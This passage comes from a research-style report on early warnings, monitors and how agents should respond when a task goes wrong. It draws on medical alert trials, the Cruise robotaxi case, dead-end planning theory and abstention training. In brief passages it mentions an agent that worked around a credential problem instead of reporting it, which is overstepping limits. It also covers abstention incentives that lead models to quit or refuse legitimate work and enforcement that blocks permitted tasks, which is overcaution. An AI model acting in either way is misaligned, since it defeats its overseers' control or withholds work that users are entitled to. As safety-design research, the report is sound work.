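The first two rows count deaths in hospital (up to day 90 in SCREEN), and the last counts all deaths within 90 days.

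Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials and found no clear reduction in deaths from any type of warning system. For systems with a predictive model, the pooled odds ratio for death was 1.22, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 2.31, which includes both a large benefit and serious harm. But this analysis used six trials with 13,716 observations in total. It left out all three trials in the table, each larger than the six combined, because they differed in setting, design or follow-up. The review doesn't refute the CONCERN result, but it gives hospitals no reason to expect that any warning system will save lives just because its predictions are accurate.

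### Warnings that nobody acts on

Yin and colleagues suggest that an accurate warning can fail because it doesn't change anyone's decision, because nobody is clearly responsible for responding, or because staff already know about the problem.

The MERIT trial, reported in 2005, shows how much a warning's value depends on the response. Twelve Australian hospitals introduced emergency teams that staff could call when they were seriously worried about a patient, or when the patient's breathing or pulse crossed a set limit. Eleven other hospitals continued as before. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes of in-hospital patients?* gives the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive-care admissions as 5.31 per 1,000 patients with the teams and 5.86 without. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

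Staff called the medical emergency team for only 30% of the patients admitted to intensive care, so many patients never got the early response that the MERIT trial was meant to test. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* compares MERIT's 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions with 48.7 per 1,000 patients at a hospital where long-term deaths after surgery did fall. That hospital had spent 12 months preparing its staff, compared with four months in MERIT. The comparison covers different kinds of patients, so it can't prove that more calls would have saved lives in MERIT.

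Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2008), in *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, reanalysed the MERIT data. For every 10% increase in the share of calls that came early, there were 2.0 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests and 0.94 fewer unexpected deaths per 10,000 admissions. They defined an early call as one not associated with a cardiac arrest or death, so a hospital with fewer cardiac arrests would have a higher share of early calls even if those calls had prevented nothing.

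Without randomisation, it is harder to separate the effect of an intervention from improvement that would have happened anyway. Outcomes in MERIT improved in hospitals both with and without the teams, but a simple before-and-after study would have attributed the improvement to the teams. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a 2026 review, found 21% lower odds of death with a widely used score based on vital signs, but eight of the 11 studies it pooled were uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of British hospital groups, found lower odds of death after sepsis screening began in each of the three groups that introduced it, but the reduction was significant in only two after adjustment for existing trends.

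Some studies compare patients by whether staff acted on their warnings. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* did this for 2,906 patients with a high-risk alert. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours and in 2.07% of the rest. But a patient who had a cardiac arrest before anyone could respond may have been counted among the rest, which would make responding look more effective than it was. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a randomised trial of such a system.

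The study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins, linked prompt responses to alerts with fewer deaths, but it has a similar limitation. It was a cohort study and did not randomise patients. Doctors may respond faster when a case is clear and easy to treat, and such patients might have done better anyway.

Even staff who want to respond to a warning may be unable to. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Many of those alerts may have been right about the danger, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave of COVID-19 needed intensive care or died. But another accurate alert prevents very little harm when every nurse is already busy with a patient in danger. An engineer watching hundreds of agents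 would have the same problem if they all ran into the same server failure.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms start to ignore the real ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. A well-known example is the system that Michigan paused, the Epic Sepsis Model, made by one of the main suppliers of electronic health records in the United States. Patient Safety Solutions summarises a 2021 independent study of the model, covering more than 38,000 hospital stays. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. The study measured accuracy, so it can't show whether the alerts helped or harmed patients.

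Some of the correct alerts also came too late to be useful. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, the model's reported performance fell from 87% to 63% when the evaluation used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before they ordered a blood culture. (These are probably AUCs rather than shares of patients, because the commentary also says the model missed two-thirds of cases.) The model had partly learned to detect signs that doctors were already worried. A monitor for AI agents would have the same weakness if it raised an alarm only after the agent itself had reported the error.

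Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in 2026 and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, but still many false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* counted every prediction separately and found about 24 false alerts for each true one. If staff spent five minutes on each alert, they would need about two hours to find one real case. Those two hours could be worthwhile if they gave staff a good chance of saving a life, but staff might stop checking well before they found the real case. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the original model's alerts in 2023.

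A developer who judges each warning separately can easily miss this effect. In the database example, suppose the developer lowers the monitor's threshold at step 5, which flags 100 more runs, each with a 10% chance of failure. Each extra warning prevents an expected loss of 90 and costs 50, so each one seems worth sending. If people respond to every warning, the total gain rises from 22,000 to 26,000. But if the extra warnings reduce the share of warnings people respond to from 90% to 60%, the gain falls from 19,800 to 15,600.

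Alarm fatigue is not inevitable. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff evaluated 89% of the 31,591 sepsis alerts from TREWS and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those cases. The hospital had asked for a version that waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. This probably made the alerts more credible, but it also reduced the lead time.

False alarms can also lead to unnecessary treatment. In SCREEN, patients with visible alerts were more likely to receive new antibiotics. Their adjusted odds were 30% higher for a new infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use, and 20% higher for starting dialysis or a similar kidney treatment. The trial can't show that the alerts caused these problems through overtreatment, but any assessment of a warning should include the effects of what people do in response.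 An agent, for example, could respond to a false alarm by restoring an old backup and erasing the morning's orders.

### When correction is the better investment

If a mistake is easy to undo, an early warning may be unnecessary. Suppose reversing a failed database move reduces the loss from 1,000 to 40. The warning at step 5 then prevents a loss of only 0.3 × 0.9 × 40, or about 11, while the interruption still causes a loss of 50. It's better to let the agent finish and fix the few moves that fail.

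Correction works only if somebody notices the failure while it can still be undone. If they notice in time with probability d, the expected loss from a failed move is 40d + 1,000(1 − d). When d is 95%, the expected loss is 88, which is too low to justify the early warning. The warning becomes worthwhile once d falls below about 85%. A deletion that a customer could undo in Railway's dashboard for 48 hours was therefore easy to correct on a weekday, but perhaps not at the start of a long holiday, when people might not notice it in time.

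Corrective labels are worth paying for when an agent often makes the same mistake and an expert knows what it should have done. The developer pays for the labels once and benefits in every later run, whereas warnings cost something each time. If training the agent to check its backups prevents 20 of the 30 failures in the example, it saves 20,000 without interrupting anyone. If the monitor still flags the 70 healthy runs and the 10 remaining failures at step 5, its net gain falls from 22,000 to 5,000. Adding the training to a working monitor would therefore gain only 3,000, before the cost of the labels. Each method is worth much less once the other is in place, so a developer should compare what each would add to the agent's existing protection.

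A correction is also worth more than a warning when a monitor can't tell which runs are failing. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early monitors could barely distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task. If flagged runs are no more likely to fail than others, a warning gives the developer no reason to interrupt one run rather than another. The developer would do better to train the agent to avoid the mistake, or to require a backup before every risky command.

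A warning is worth more than a correction when the right action depends on something the agent can't see or do. An agent can learn from labels to make backups, but the PocketOS agent could not have learned from them how to restore data from a site it had no access to. Warnings are also useful for rare failures, where an expert has few examples to label, as long as someone is available to respond and the warning reaches them before the damage is permanent.

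## What should the agent do when every option risks harm?

The half-finished database move, with its garbled addresses, leaves the shop's agent in a no-safe-option state. It has five broad options.

| Option | What the shop's agent would do | How this could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Finish the move and repair the addresses later | It garbles more addresses |
| Stop | Issue no more commands | Parcels go to the wrong houses |
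| Contain | Block the printing of shipping labels | Every parcel is late, including those with correct addresses |
| Ask | Send the owner a question and wait | Parcels go out while the owner is asleep |
| Hand over | Give control to a database engineer, with an account of the state | The engineer acts on an incomplete account |

The agent can combine these options, for example by blocking the labels and then calling the engineer. The effects of stopping depend on what the agent leaves running, so stopping isn't necessarily neutral even though the agent does nothing further.

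### A robotaxi that tried to stop safely

Engineers of automated vehicles began thinking about the problem of stopping before developers of language-model agents did. When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, this state doesn't have to be the least risky one available.

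On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, which was its routine for reaching a minimal risk condition. She was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Staff at a remote assistance centre connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. It stopped only because a wheel was slipping against the pedestrian's body, which the software registered as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

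Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, quotes Cruise as saying that after some collisions the car might "attempt to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary". Cruise said the new software would have kept the car where it was.

Staying put can also be dangerous. Two months before the accident, a line of stationary Cruise cars had blocked streets in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly. Cruise no longer operates, but the problem continues. In *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, Moon (2026) reports that the regulator found a pattern of such interference and demanded a solution from manufacturers. Texas now requires emergency response plans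 from operators after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

International rules are moving towards a more modest description of stopping. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises a draft amendment to a global regulation that would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of its tables. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering society that defines many of the field's terms, identifies a gap in the reporting rules. Manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach the required condition, but not when it reaches that condition in an unsafe place, such as across the exit of a fire station, or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way.

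The Cruise case also shows how a handover can fail after people take control. Cruise's incident team first classed the accident as minor, relying on the remote centre's description, although notes of later interviews suggest that remote staff had seen the car pulling over after the impact. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate and filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day. Cruise's staff planned to play a video that showed the dragging, but they did not point it out, and connection problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. An agent would make the same mistake if it handed an engineer a log of 400 commands without mentioning that command 212 deleted a table.

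### Planning when failure can't be ruled out

Standard methods for planning under uncertainty look for the plan that reaches a goal with the lowest expected penalty, and assume that at least one plan is certain to reach it. If every plan might lead to a dead end, and never reaching the goal carries an infinite penalty, then every plan has an infinite expected penalty and the method can't choose between them. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two ways to rank such plans.

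Under the success-first rule, the planner finds the plans most likely to reach the goal and uses cost only to choose between plans that tie. The rule is meant for cases such as an expedition to Mount Everest, where no saving could justify a higher risk of death.

The finite-penalty rule is meant for cases where failure causes a finite loss. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone with an expensive ticket for a concert in another city that evening. A private jet would almost guarantee arriving on time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the sensible choice.

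It seems natural to charge a penalty D whenever the agent enters a dead end, but this can produce an odd result. Suppose D is 100, and the only action in some state costs 1.01 and has a 1% chance of reaching the goal. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, so this state looks worse than a dead end even though success is still possible. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up anywhere for the price D:

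J(s) = min{D, minₐ [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′)]}

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, C(s, a) is the cost of action a, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The agent gives up when every way of continuing has an expected cost of at least D.

If the penalty D is large enough, both rules recommend the same plans. Below that threshold, two plans can score equally under the finite-penalty rule even when their chances of success are very different. In an example from the paper, one action costs 3 and always works, while another costs 1 and works half the time. With D = 4, the unreliable action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the reliable one.

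Neither rule fully describes an agent that can do harm. Success-first planning counts harm only in the runs that reach the goal, so a plan that ruins a customer database when it fails can rank equally with one that fails harmlessly. The finite-penalty rule applies the same penalty D for giving up in every state, although the harm of stopping varies a great deal. For the shop's agent, stopping before the move does almost no harm, while stopping halfway sends parcels to the wrong houses.

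MCMP, one of the later versions described in Otsubo's *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024), still puts success first but also counts the costs that a failed run builds up on its way into a dead end. This is an improvement, but it leaves out any damage the agent does after the point of no return. Otsubo considers success-first planning too conservative because it may accept any cost for a slightly better chance of success. He proposes limiting the probability of failure and choosing the lowest-cost plan within that limit.

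### One decision under different rules

"Conservative" here means reluctant to risk missing the goal, which can make an agent reckless about everything else. Suppose continuing has a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of causing harm of 100. Stopping is certain to cause harm of 30, and handing over has an expected harm of 40, but neither completes the task. The table gives the net value of each option for two values of success.

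| Option | Chance of success | Expected harm | Net value if success is worth 200 | Net value if success is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10% | 90 | −70 | 10 |
| Stop | 0% | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| Hand over | 0% | 40 | −40 | −40 |

Under the success-first rule, the agent continues whatever success is worth, because 10% is the highest chance available. If it minimises expected harm, it stops. If it weighs success against harm, and success is worth S, continuing beats stopping only when:

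0.1 × S − 90 > −30, so S > 600

An agent trained only to complete tasks behaves much like the success-first planner. It can do damage even when it estimates the risk correctly, because it would continue despite knowing that it had a 90% chance of causing harm.

A limit on the probability of failure doesn't help much here. Every option fails at least 90% of the time, so no plan can satisfy a limit below 90%. With a limit of 95%, the plan with the least expected harm is to continue in half of such cases, chosen at random, and stop in the rest, for an average harm of 60. Otsubo's method can produce such randomised plans, but few shop owners would want their agent to make this decision at random.

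The figure for handing over depends on how likely the engineer is to respond in time. If the harm is 20 with a timely response and 60 without one, and the two are equally likely, the average is 40. Handing over becomes better than stopping once the chance of a timely response is above 75%, so the agent needs to know who is on call before it can choose well.

The engineer may also be able to finish the job. If the engineer does so in 10% of cases and the expected harm stays at 40, handing over is as likely to succeed as continuing and has less than half the expected harm. It is also better than stopping if success is worth more than 100.

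### What a mentor can guarantee

An agent that asks for help, unlike one that hands over, keeps control and carries out the advice itself. Theorists have studied this most closely in work on learning with a mentor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) scores each step by the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe, then multiplies these chances to get the overall score. Small risks that an average would hide can therefore lower the score sharply over many steps. If each step is 99.9% safe, the agent has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

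The paper first proves that when there is no limit on how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be, any agent that rarely asks for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. But if the mentor follows a policy simple enough to learn, an agent can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of steps.

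Plaut and colleagues later extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward in environments with irreversible actions, where "Heaven or Hell" defeats any learner without help. Their agent works as follows:

1. It works out what an ordinary learning algorithm would do in the current state.
2. It looks for a similar state in which the mentor recommended that same action.
3. If it finds one close enough, it takes the action.
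4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the advice and remembers it.

As the number of steps grows, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

This depends on advice carrying over between similar states. In the formal version, using advice from state s′ in state s changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × ‖s − s′‖, where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states and L is a constant. If L is 2 and the states are 0.01 apart, using the advice lowers that chance by at most two percentage points. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to tell when a state is unfamiliar. That is difficult when a tiny difference matters, such as whether a command will run on the test database or the live one.

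The agent may also need help for a very long time. In the guarantee for avoiding catastrophe, the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 534,000 with ten. A language-model agent's situation has far more than ten dimensions, unless someone finds a very compact way to describe it.

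The theory also assumes a mentor is always available and answers before the agent has to act. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, which was quick for people but too slow for a car that moved after a twentieth of a second. The car also needs a safe place to wait for an answer.

Even a perfect mentor can't remove the harm from a state with no safe option, because the mentor can only recommend an action the agent could already take. If the least harmful action causes harm of 30, the mentor will recommend it, and an agent that follows the advice will cause that harm. Its regret will still be zero, because the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor. An agent that learns from a mistaken mentor will be about as mistaken.

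A mentor therefore helps when the agent lacks knowledge, but a handover can also help when the agent lacks the power to fix the problem. No expert could have told PocketOS's agent which command would restore the database, because only Railway's engineers could restore it.

### Assuming that it is safe to do nothing

A mentor isn't always available, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that works alone but can decline to act. At each step it either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

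Liaw and Plaut show that an agent can learn in this setting by committing only within a trusted region around what it already knows. Its average shortfall compared with the best choices then falls towards zero, as long as the situations it meets keep coming from the same distribution. They also prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough.

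No algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee a good result when every situation is far from familiar and the agent can't tell whether committing would earn a reward of 1 each time or cause a disaster. Abstaining doesn't teach the agent which is true. If it never commits, it may miss a reward at every step, but if it commits once to find out, it may cause the disaster.

All of this assumes that abstaining is safe. A fixed, known harm from stopping would be easy to handle. If stopping always earns −30, one can add 30 to every reward, so that stopping earns 0 again and the proofs still apply. The difficulty comes when the harm of stopping differs between situations and the agent doesn't know it. Suppose continuing would do 10 units of harm and stopping would do 30. An agent that assumes stopping is harmless will stop and do three times the damage. To learn how much harm stopping does, it would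 have to stop in dangerous situations and see what happens, but abstaining was meant to spare it from risking harm in order to learn.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a more limited kind of abstention for language-model agents, in which software blocks the next tool call without ending the task. The agent must name what is missing and act accordingly. If it lacks a required detail, it asks for it. If it can't confirm the current state, it makes one limited check and hands the task over if the check fails. If it lacks permission for a binding or high-impact action, it explains the consequences and asks for approval.

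In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios with seven model families, this kind of enforcement blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. It scored 75% to 92% for usability on tasks the agent had permission to do, so it also obstructed some legitimate work. Blocking the next call would have helped PocketOS, where nothing bad happened until the agent sent the deletion. In the half-finished database move, the harm continues between calls, so the agent also needs permission to contain the damage while it waits.

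### Changing the aim

Inside a dead end, Kolobov and colleagues' success-first rule gives every plan the same value, so it can't guide the agent any further.

When doctors can no longer cure a patient, they change their aim to relieving pain and breathlessness, stopping treatments that only cause distress, and giving the family time and honest information. Comfort care has its own standards, and staff can do it well or badly even though the patient will die either way. An agent can similarly switch from completing the task to its remaining duties, such as preventing further damage, preserving anything that might help recovery, and reporting accurately what happened.

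In medicine, a patient or family normally takes part in the decision to move from seeking a cure to comfort care. An agent that makes a similar decision alone could abandon a task the owner still wanted to attempt. Moving to comfort care too early can also make a poor prognosis come true. But doctors can relieve symptoms while they continue to look for a cure, and an agent can often limit the damage while somebody looks for a way to recover.

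### Raising concerns before the work begins

The easiest time to avoid a bad stopping point is before the task starts. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic gives the example of a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about rather than stop halfway through. It asks Claude to raise concerns before starting a task where possible, because an unfinished action can do more harm than either finishing it or never starting. Anthropic also tells Claude that it can simply report that it sees no way to do a task as specified, which is much better than bypassing a safeguard.

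OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, addresses the problem in its guidance on side effects. OpenAI wants its models to prefer steps they can reverse, for instance by backing up a file before changing it, and to check with the user when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences.

This is good advice, but it works best for problems the agent can foresee. The shop's agent could have tested the new tables on a copy of ten addresses and found the fault before touching the live data. The surgeon's rule helps less when an unexpected problem appears halfway through, because it is then too late to decline. A surgeon who finds a bleed during an operation has to control it before doing anything else, even ending the operation.

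Published guidance also only describes how a model is meant to behave. Three months after Anthropic published the constitution, PocketOS's agent, which ran on a Claude model, worked around its credential problem instead of reporting it. This one incident shows that a developer can't rely on the guidance alone, though not how often models follow it.

### A fixed fallback or the agent's judgement

A developer can give the agent a fixed response for when it gets into trouble, or let it choose what to do. The main argument for a fixed response is that an agent in trouble has often misunderstood its situation. Cruise's car mistook its collision for a side impact and chose a manoeuvre that would have been reasonable after one. A rule that the car must stay still after hitting an unidentified object until a person has looked would have prevented the dragging, without the car needing to understand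 what had happened. Other people can also plan around a fixed response and test it in advance.

Judgement has to be quite accurate to do better. Suppose continuing is right in half of all difficult cases and stopping is right in the other half. Wrongly stopping costs 50, and wrongly continuing costs 500. Compared with an agent that always stops, an agent that judges each case gains 50 whenever it correctly continues and loses 500 whenever it wrongly continues. If it is wrong in a share e of both kinds of case, judgement is better only when:

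50 × (1 − e) > 500 × e, so e < 9%

Nobody has measured this error rate for agents that have no safe option. But early monitors of coding agents did little better than chance at telling failing attempts from successful ones at the same task, so an error rate below 9% seems optimistic for now.

The argument for judgement is that no fixed response is right everywhere. A driverless car injured a pedestrian by pulling over, but a car that stays put can block an ambulance. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how Waymo's driverless cars, which are spreading to at least 15 American cities, keep meeting situations for which they have no scripted response. Language-model agents work in a much wider range of settings than cars. "Stop and wait" is a sensible default for an agent editing a draft, but not for one that has switched off a hospital's old booking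 system and not yet switched on the new one.

A fixed response can still vary from task to task, however. The agent can use its judgement before it starts, when it has time to think and can ask questions, and then follow the agreed plan if something goes wrong. For the database move, the agent and the shop's owner could agree that if addresses come out garbled, the agent will block the shipping labels, keep accepting orders, leave both sets of tables untouched and phone a named engineer. They could also agree how long it should wait for an answer and whom to call next. The agent would still have to recognise that it was in trouble, but it wouldn't have to invent a response when its understanding was least reliable.

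## How should recognition be trained?

A plan agreed in advance helps only if the agent notices when to use it. Training it to notice could take five steps:

1. Gather states from the agent's own runs, including runs that went badly and then succeeded.
2. Estimate the chance of success from each state.
3. Train a detector, or the agent itself, to predict that chance.
4. Reward accurate declarations, so that the agent gives up on lost runs but not on others.
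5. Train what the agent does next as a separate skill.

Researchers have tested parts of every step on language-model agents, but the full sequence is a proposal.

| Step | Tested on language-model agents | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Gather states | Cutting off recorded runs at each turn, building pairs of possible and impossible tasks | Pairing real lost runs with near-identical ones that the agent can still save |
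| Estimate prospects | Continuing copies of a run from saved states | Training on states that many continuations have certified as lost |
| Train a detector or the agent | Both | Training the two together as checks on each other |
| Reward declarations | Rewards for judging feasibility and for asking for help | A threshold that matches the real stakes |
| Train the response | Choosing between asking, searching and acting | Containing damage and handing over |

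### Where the labels come from

The easiest label to get is how the run ended, because it is already in the log. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs, cut each one off after every turn, and asked a model whether the agent could still finish within its budget. They then compared each answer with the run's final result. This method counts a failed run as impossible from its first turn, even if it started with a 60% chance of success.

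The noise in final outcomes averages out if a detector is trained to predict probabilities. When three of ten similar runs succeed, it learns to predict about a 30% chance of success. A detector that can output only "possible" or "impossible" will tend to output "impossible" for all ten. Final outcomes are also misleading labels when somebody stopped the run early, because stopping a run makes it a failure even if it could have succeeded.

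Experts can judge a run that is too risky to continue, but they are slow. The cardiac-arrest reviews by Elmer and colleagues took about 40 minutes of expert time per case. Judges may also answer a different question from the developer's. When AI judges marked the first mistake in failed coding runs, two-thirds of the marked steps had not lowered the agent's chance of success.

Continuing several copies of a run from the same step directly measures how likely it is to succeed from there, but Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations to trace one failed run. The search in *When to Ask for Help* could reduce this number by testing the middle of a run and then repeating the test within one half. A run of 100 steps would take seven tests, or 168 continuations at 24 per test. However, the search relies on a stuck robot staying stuck. An agent's chance of success can rise again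 after falling, which could send the search into the wrong half.

With 2,400 continuations, a developer can test 100 states 24 times each or 2,400 states once each. Testing more states will usually train a better detector, because the noise averages out across similar states. Testing the same state repeatedly is better for checking the detector or certifying that a particular run is lost.

Developers can also create impossible tasks themselves. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) describes mathematics problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition needed to solve them. Another easily obtained training signal is the model's own confidence. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to answer "I'm not sure" wherever their original confidence was low. That confidence separated right from wrong answers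 with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, but this training reinforces errors the model is confident about.

| Source of labels | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | Almost none | One noisy result per run, misleading if somebody gave up |
| Expert judgement | High | Hindsight, and attention to mistakes instead of prospects |
| Repeated continuation | High in computing time | Applies to one agent and budget, and the copy may leave out a way to recover |
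| Safety critic | Low once trained | Guesses about situations missing from its data |
| Deliberately impossible tasks | Moderate | Artificial cases, and possibly an overlooked solution |
| The model's own confidence | Almost none | Repeats the model's blind spots |

### Safety critics

A safety critic is a network that predicts the risk of a future accident, so nobody has to rerun each situation. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained one for robots with this formula:

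Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the robot has already broken a safety constraint and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. With γ = 1, Q_risk is the probability that the robot will ever break the constraint. If a proposed action's risk is above a chosen limit, a second policy takes over and looks for a safer action. The critic first learns from recorded violations, without needing any successful runs, and keeps learning as the robot works.

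Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times as efficient as the next best method in simulation, and three times as efficient on a physical robot, by the paper's measure of successes against violations. But its critic estimates risk as if the robot will keep behaving as it does now, whereas Dead-end Discovery evaluates a situation as if every later decision will be the best possible. A high risk estimate from the critic therefore means that this robot is likely to fail, but the situation may still be recoverable with better decisions.

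Later robotics work uses similar estimates to choose what to do after a failure. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) applies the idea to a robot's planner, and *FAR* (2026) uses a critic to pick promising retries that differ from the failed action.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a comparable critic for language-model agents. At 1,036 points in simulated tasks, they copied the environment and tried every kind of action available there, such as asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. After that one forced turn, the agent finished the run on its own. A small model learned to predict whether each action would lead to success, how much it would cost, and whether the agent would make an irreversible change without authorisation.

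Letting this model choose the agent's actions raised the benchmark's overall score by up to 0.0575. The result depended heavily on how often the model overrode the agent. The most reliable version handed control back to the agent for the rest of the run after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row.

Liu and colleagues ran only one continuation per action, and show that this can distort the part of training that ranks actions. Suppose one action does better than another by 0.05 nine times out of ten, and worse by 1 the tenth time. It is worse on average but ranks higher because it wins most comparisons. This is a serious weakness in a critic meant to prevent rare disasters. The ranking also skips states where every action scores the same, such as dead ends, though the critic can still learn from them that success is unlikely.

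### What a declaration should pay

Suppose an agent has a probability p of success. Success pays 1, declaring the run unrecoverable pays x, and a failure that the agent didn't declare pays −k. Continuing is worth:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p(1 + k) − k

Declaring is better when x is greater than this, so the agent should declare when:

p < (x + k) / (1 + k)

| Pay for declaring (x) | Penalty for undeclared failure (k) | Declare below |
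|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0 | 1/9 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 9 | 90% |

Ordinary training, with x and k both at 0, never gives the agent a reason to declare, even in a dead end. A reward of 0.2 for declaring gives it one, but an agent with a 15% chance of succeeding at a hard task then gets more reward on average by quitting than by trying. If it always quits, it gets no practice at hard tasks and may never improve. A penalty of 1/4 with no reward for declaring would have the same effect, because the threshold is the same and the agent's choice depends only on the threshold. Rewarding declarations is also risky if the agent can start another task after quitting, because it can then collect the 0.2 repeatedly.

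The penalty should reflect the harm of an undeclared failure, but this can lead the agent to declare a run unrecoverable when it could still succeed. If an undeclared failure does half as much harm as a success does good, k is 0.5 and the agent should stop when its chance of success is below 33%. Stopping at 30% may be sensible, but the run is not unrecoverable. It would be better to train the agent to report its chance of success and to make stopping a separate decision. A penalty equal to the squared error of the reported probability encourages an honest estimate, because the expected penalty is lowest when the agent reports its true chance.

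No scoring rule can guarantee that the estimate is accurate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) says its own rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model accurately estimates its chance of being right.

### Teaching models to say "I don't know"

Most evidence about these incentives comes from question answering, where a wrong answer can be much worse than none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests should state the required confidence, such as 90% with a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer. But stating the penalty may not be enough. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time about penalties as high as 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

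Training with the penalty worked better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so λ has the same role as k. The table shows their results on difficult mathematics problems.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
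| 10 | 91% | About 63% | 2.75% | 34% |

A moderate penalty nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced correct ones by one percentage point. On logic puzzles, the model trained with λ = 10 at one point abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but that rate later fell to 10%. The model trained with λ = 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead varied the reward for "I don't know" and kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. They trained two small models on medical exam questions.

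| Pay for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite correct | Granite "I don't know" | Qwen correct | Qwen "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |
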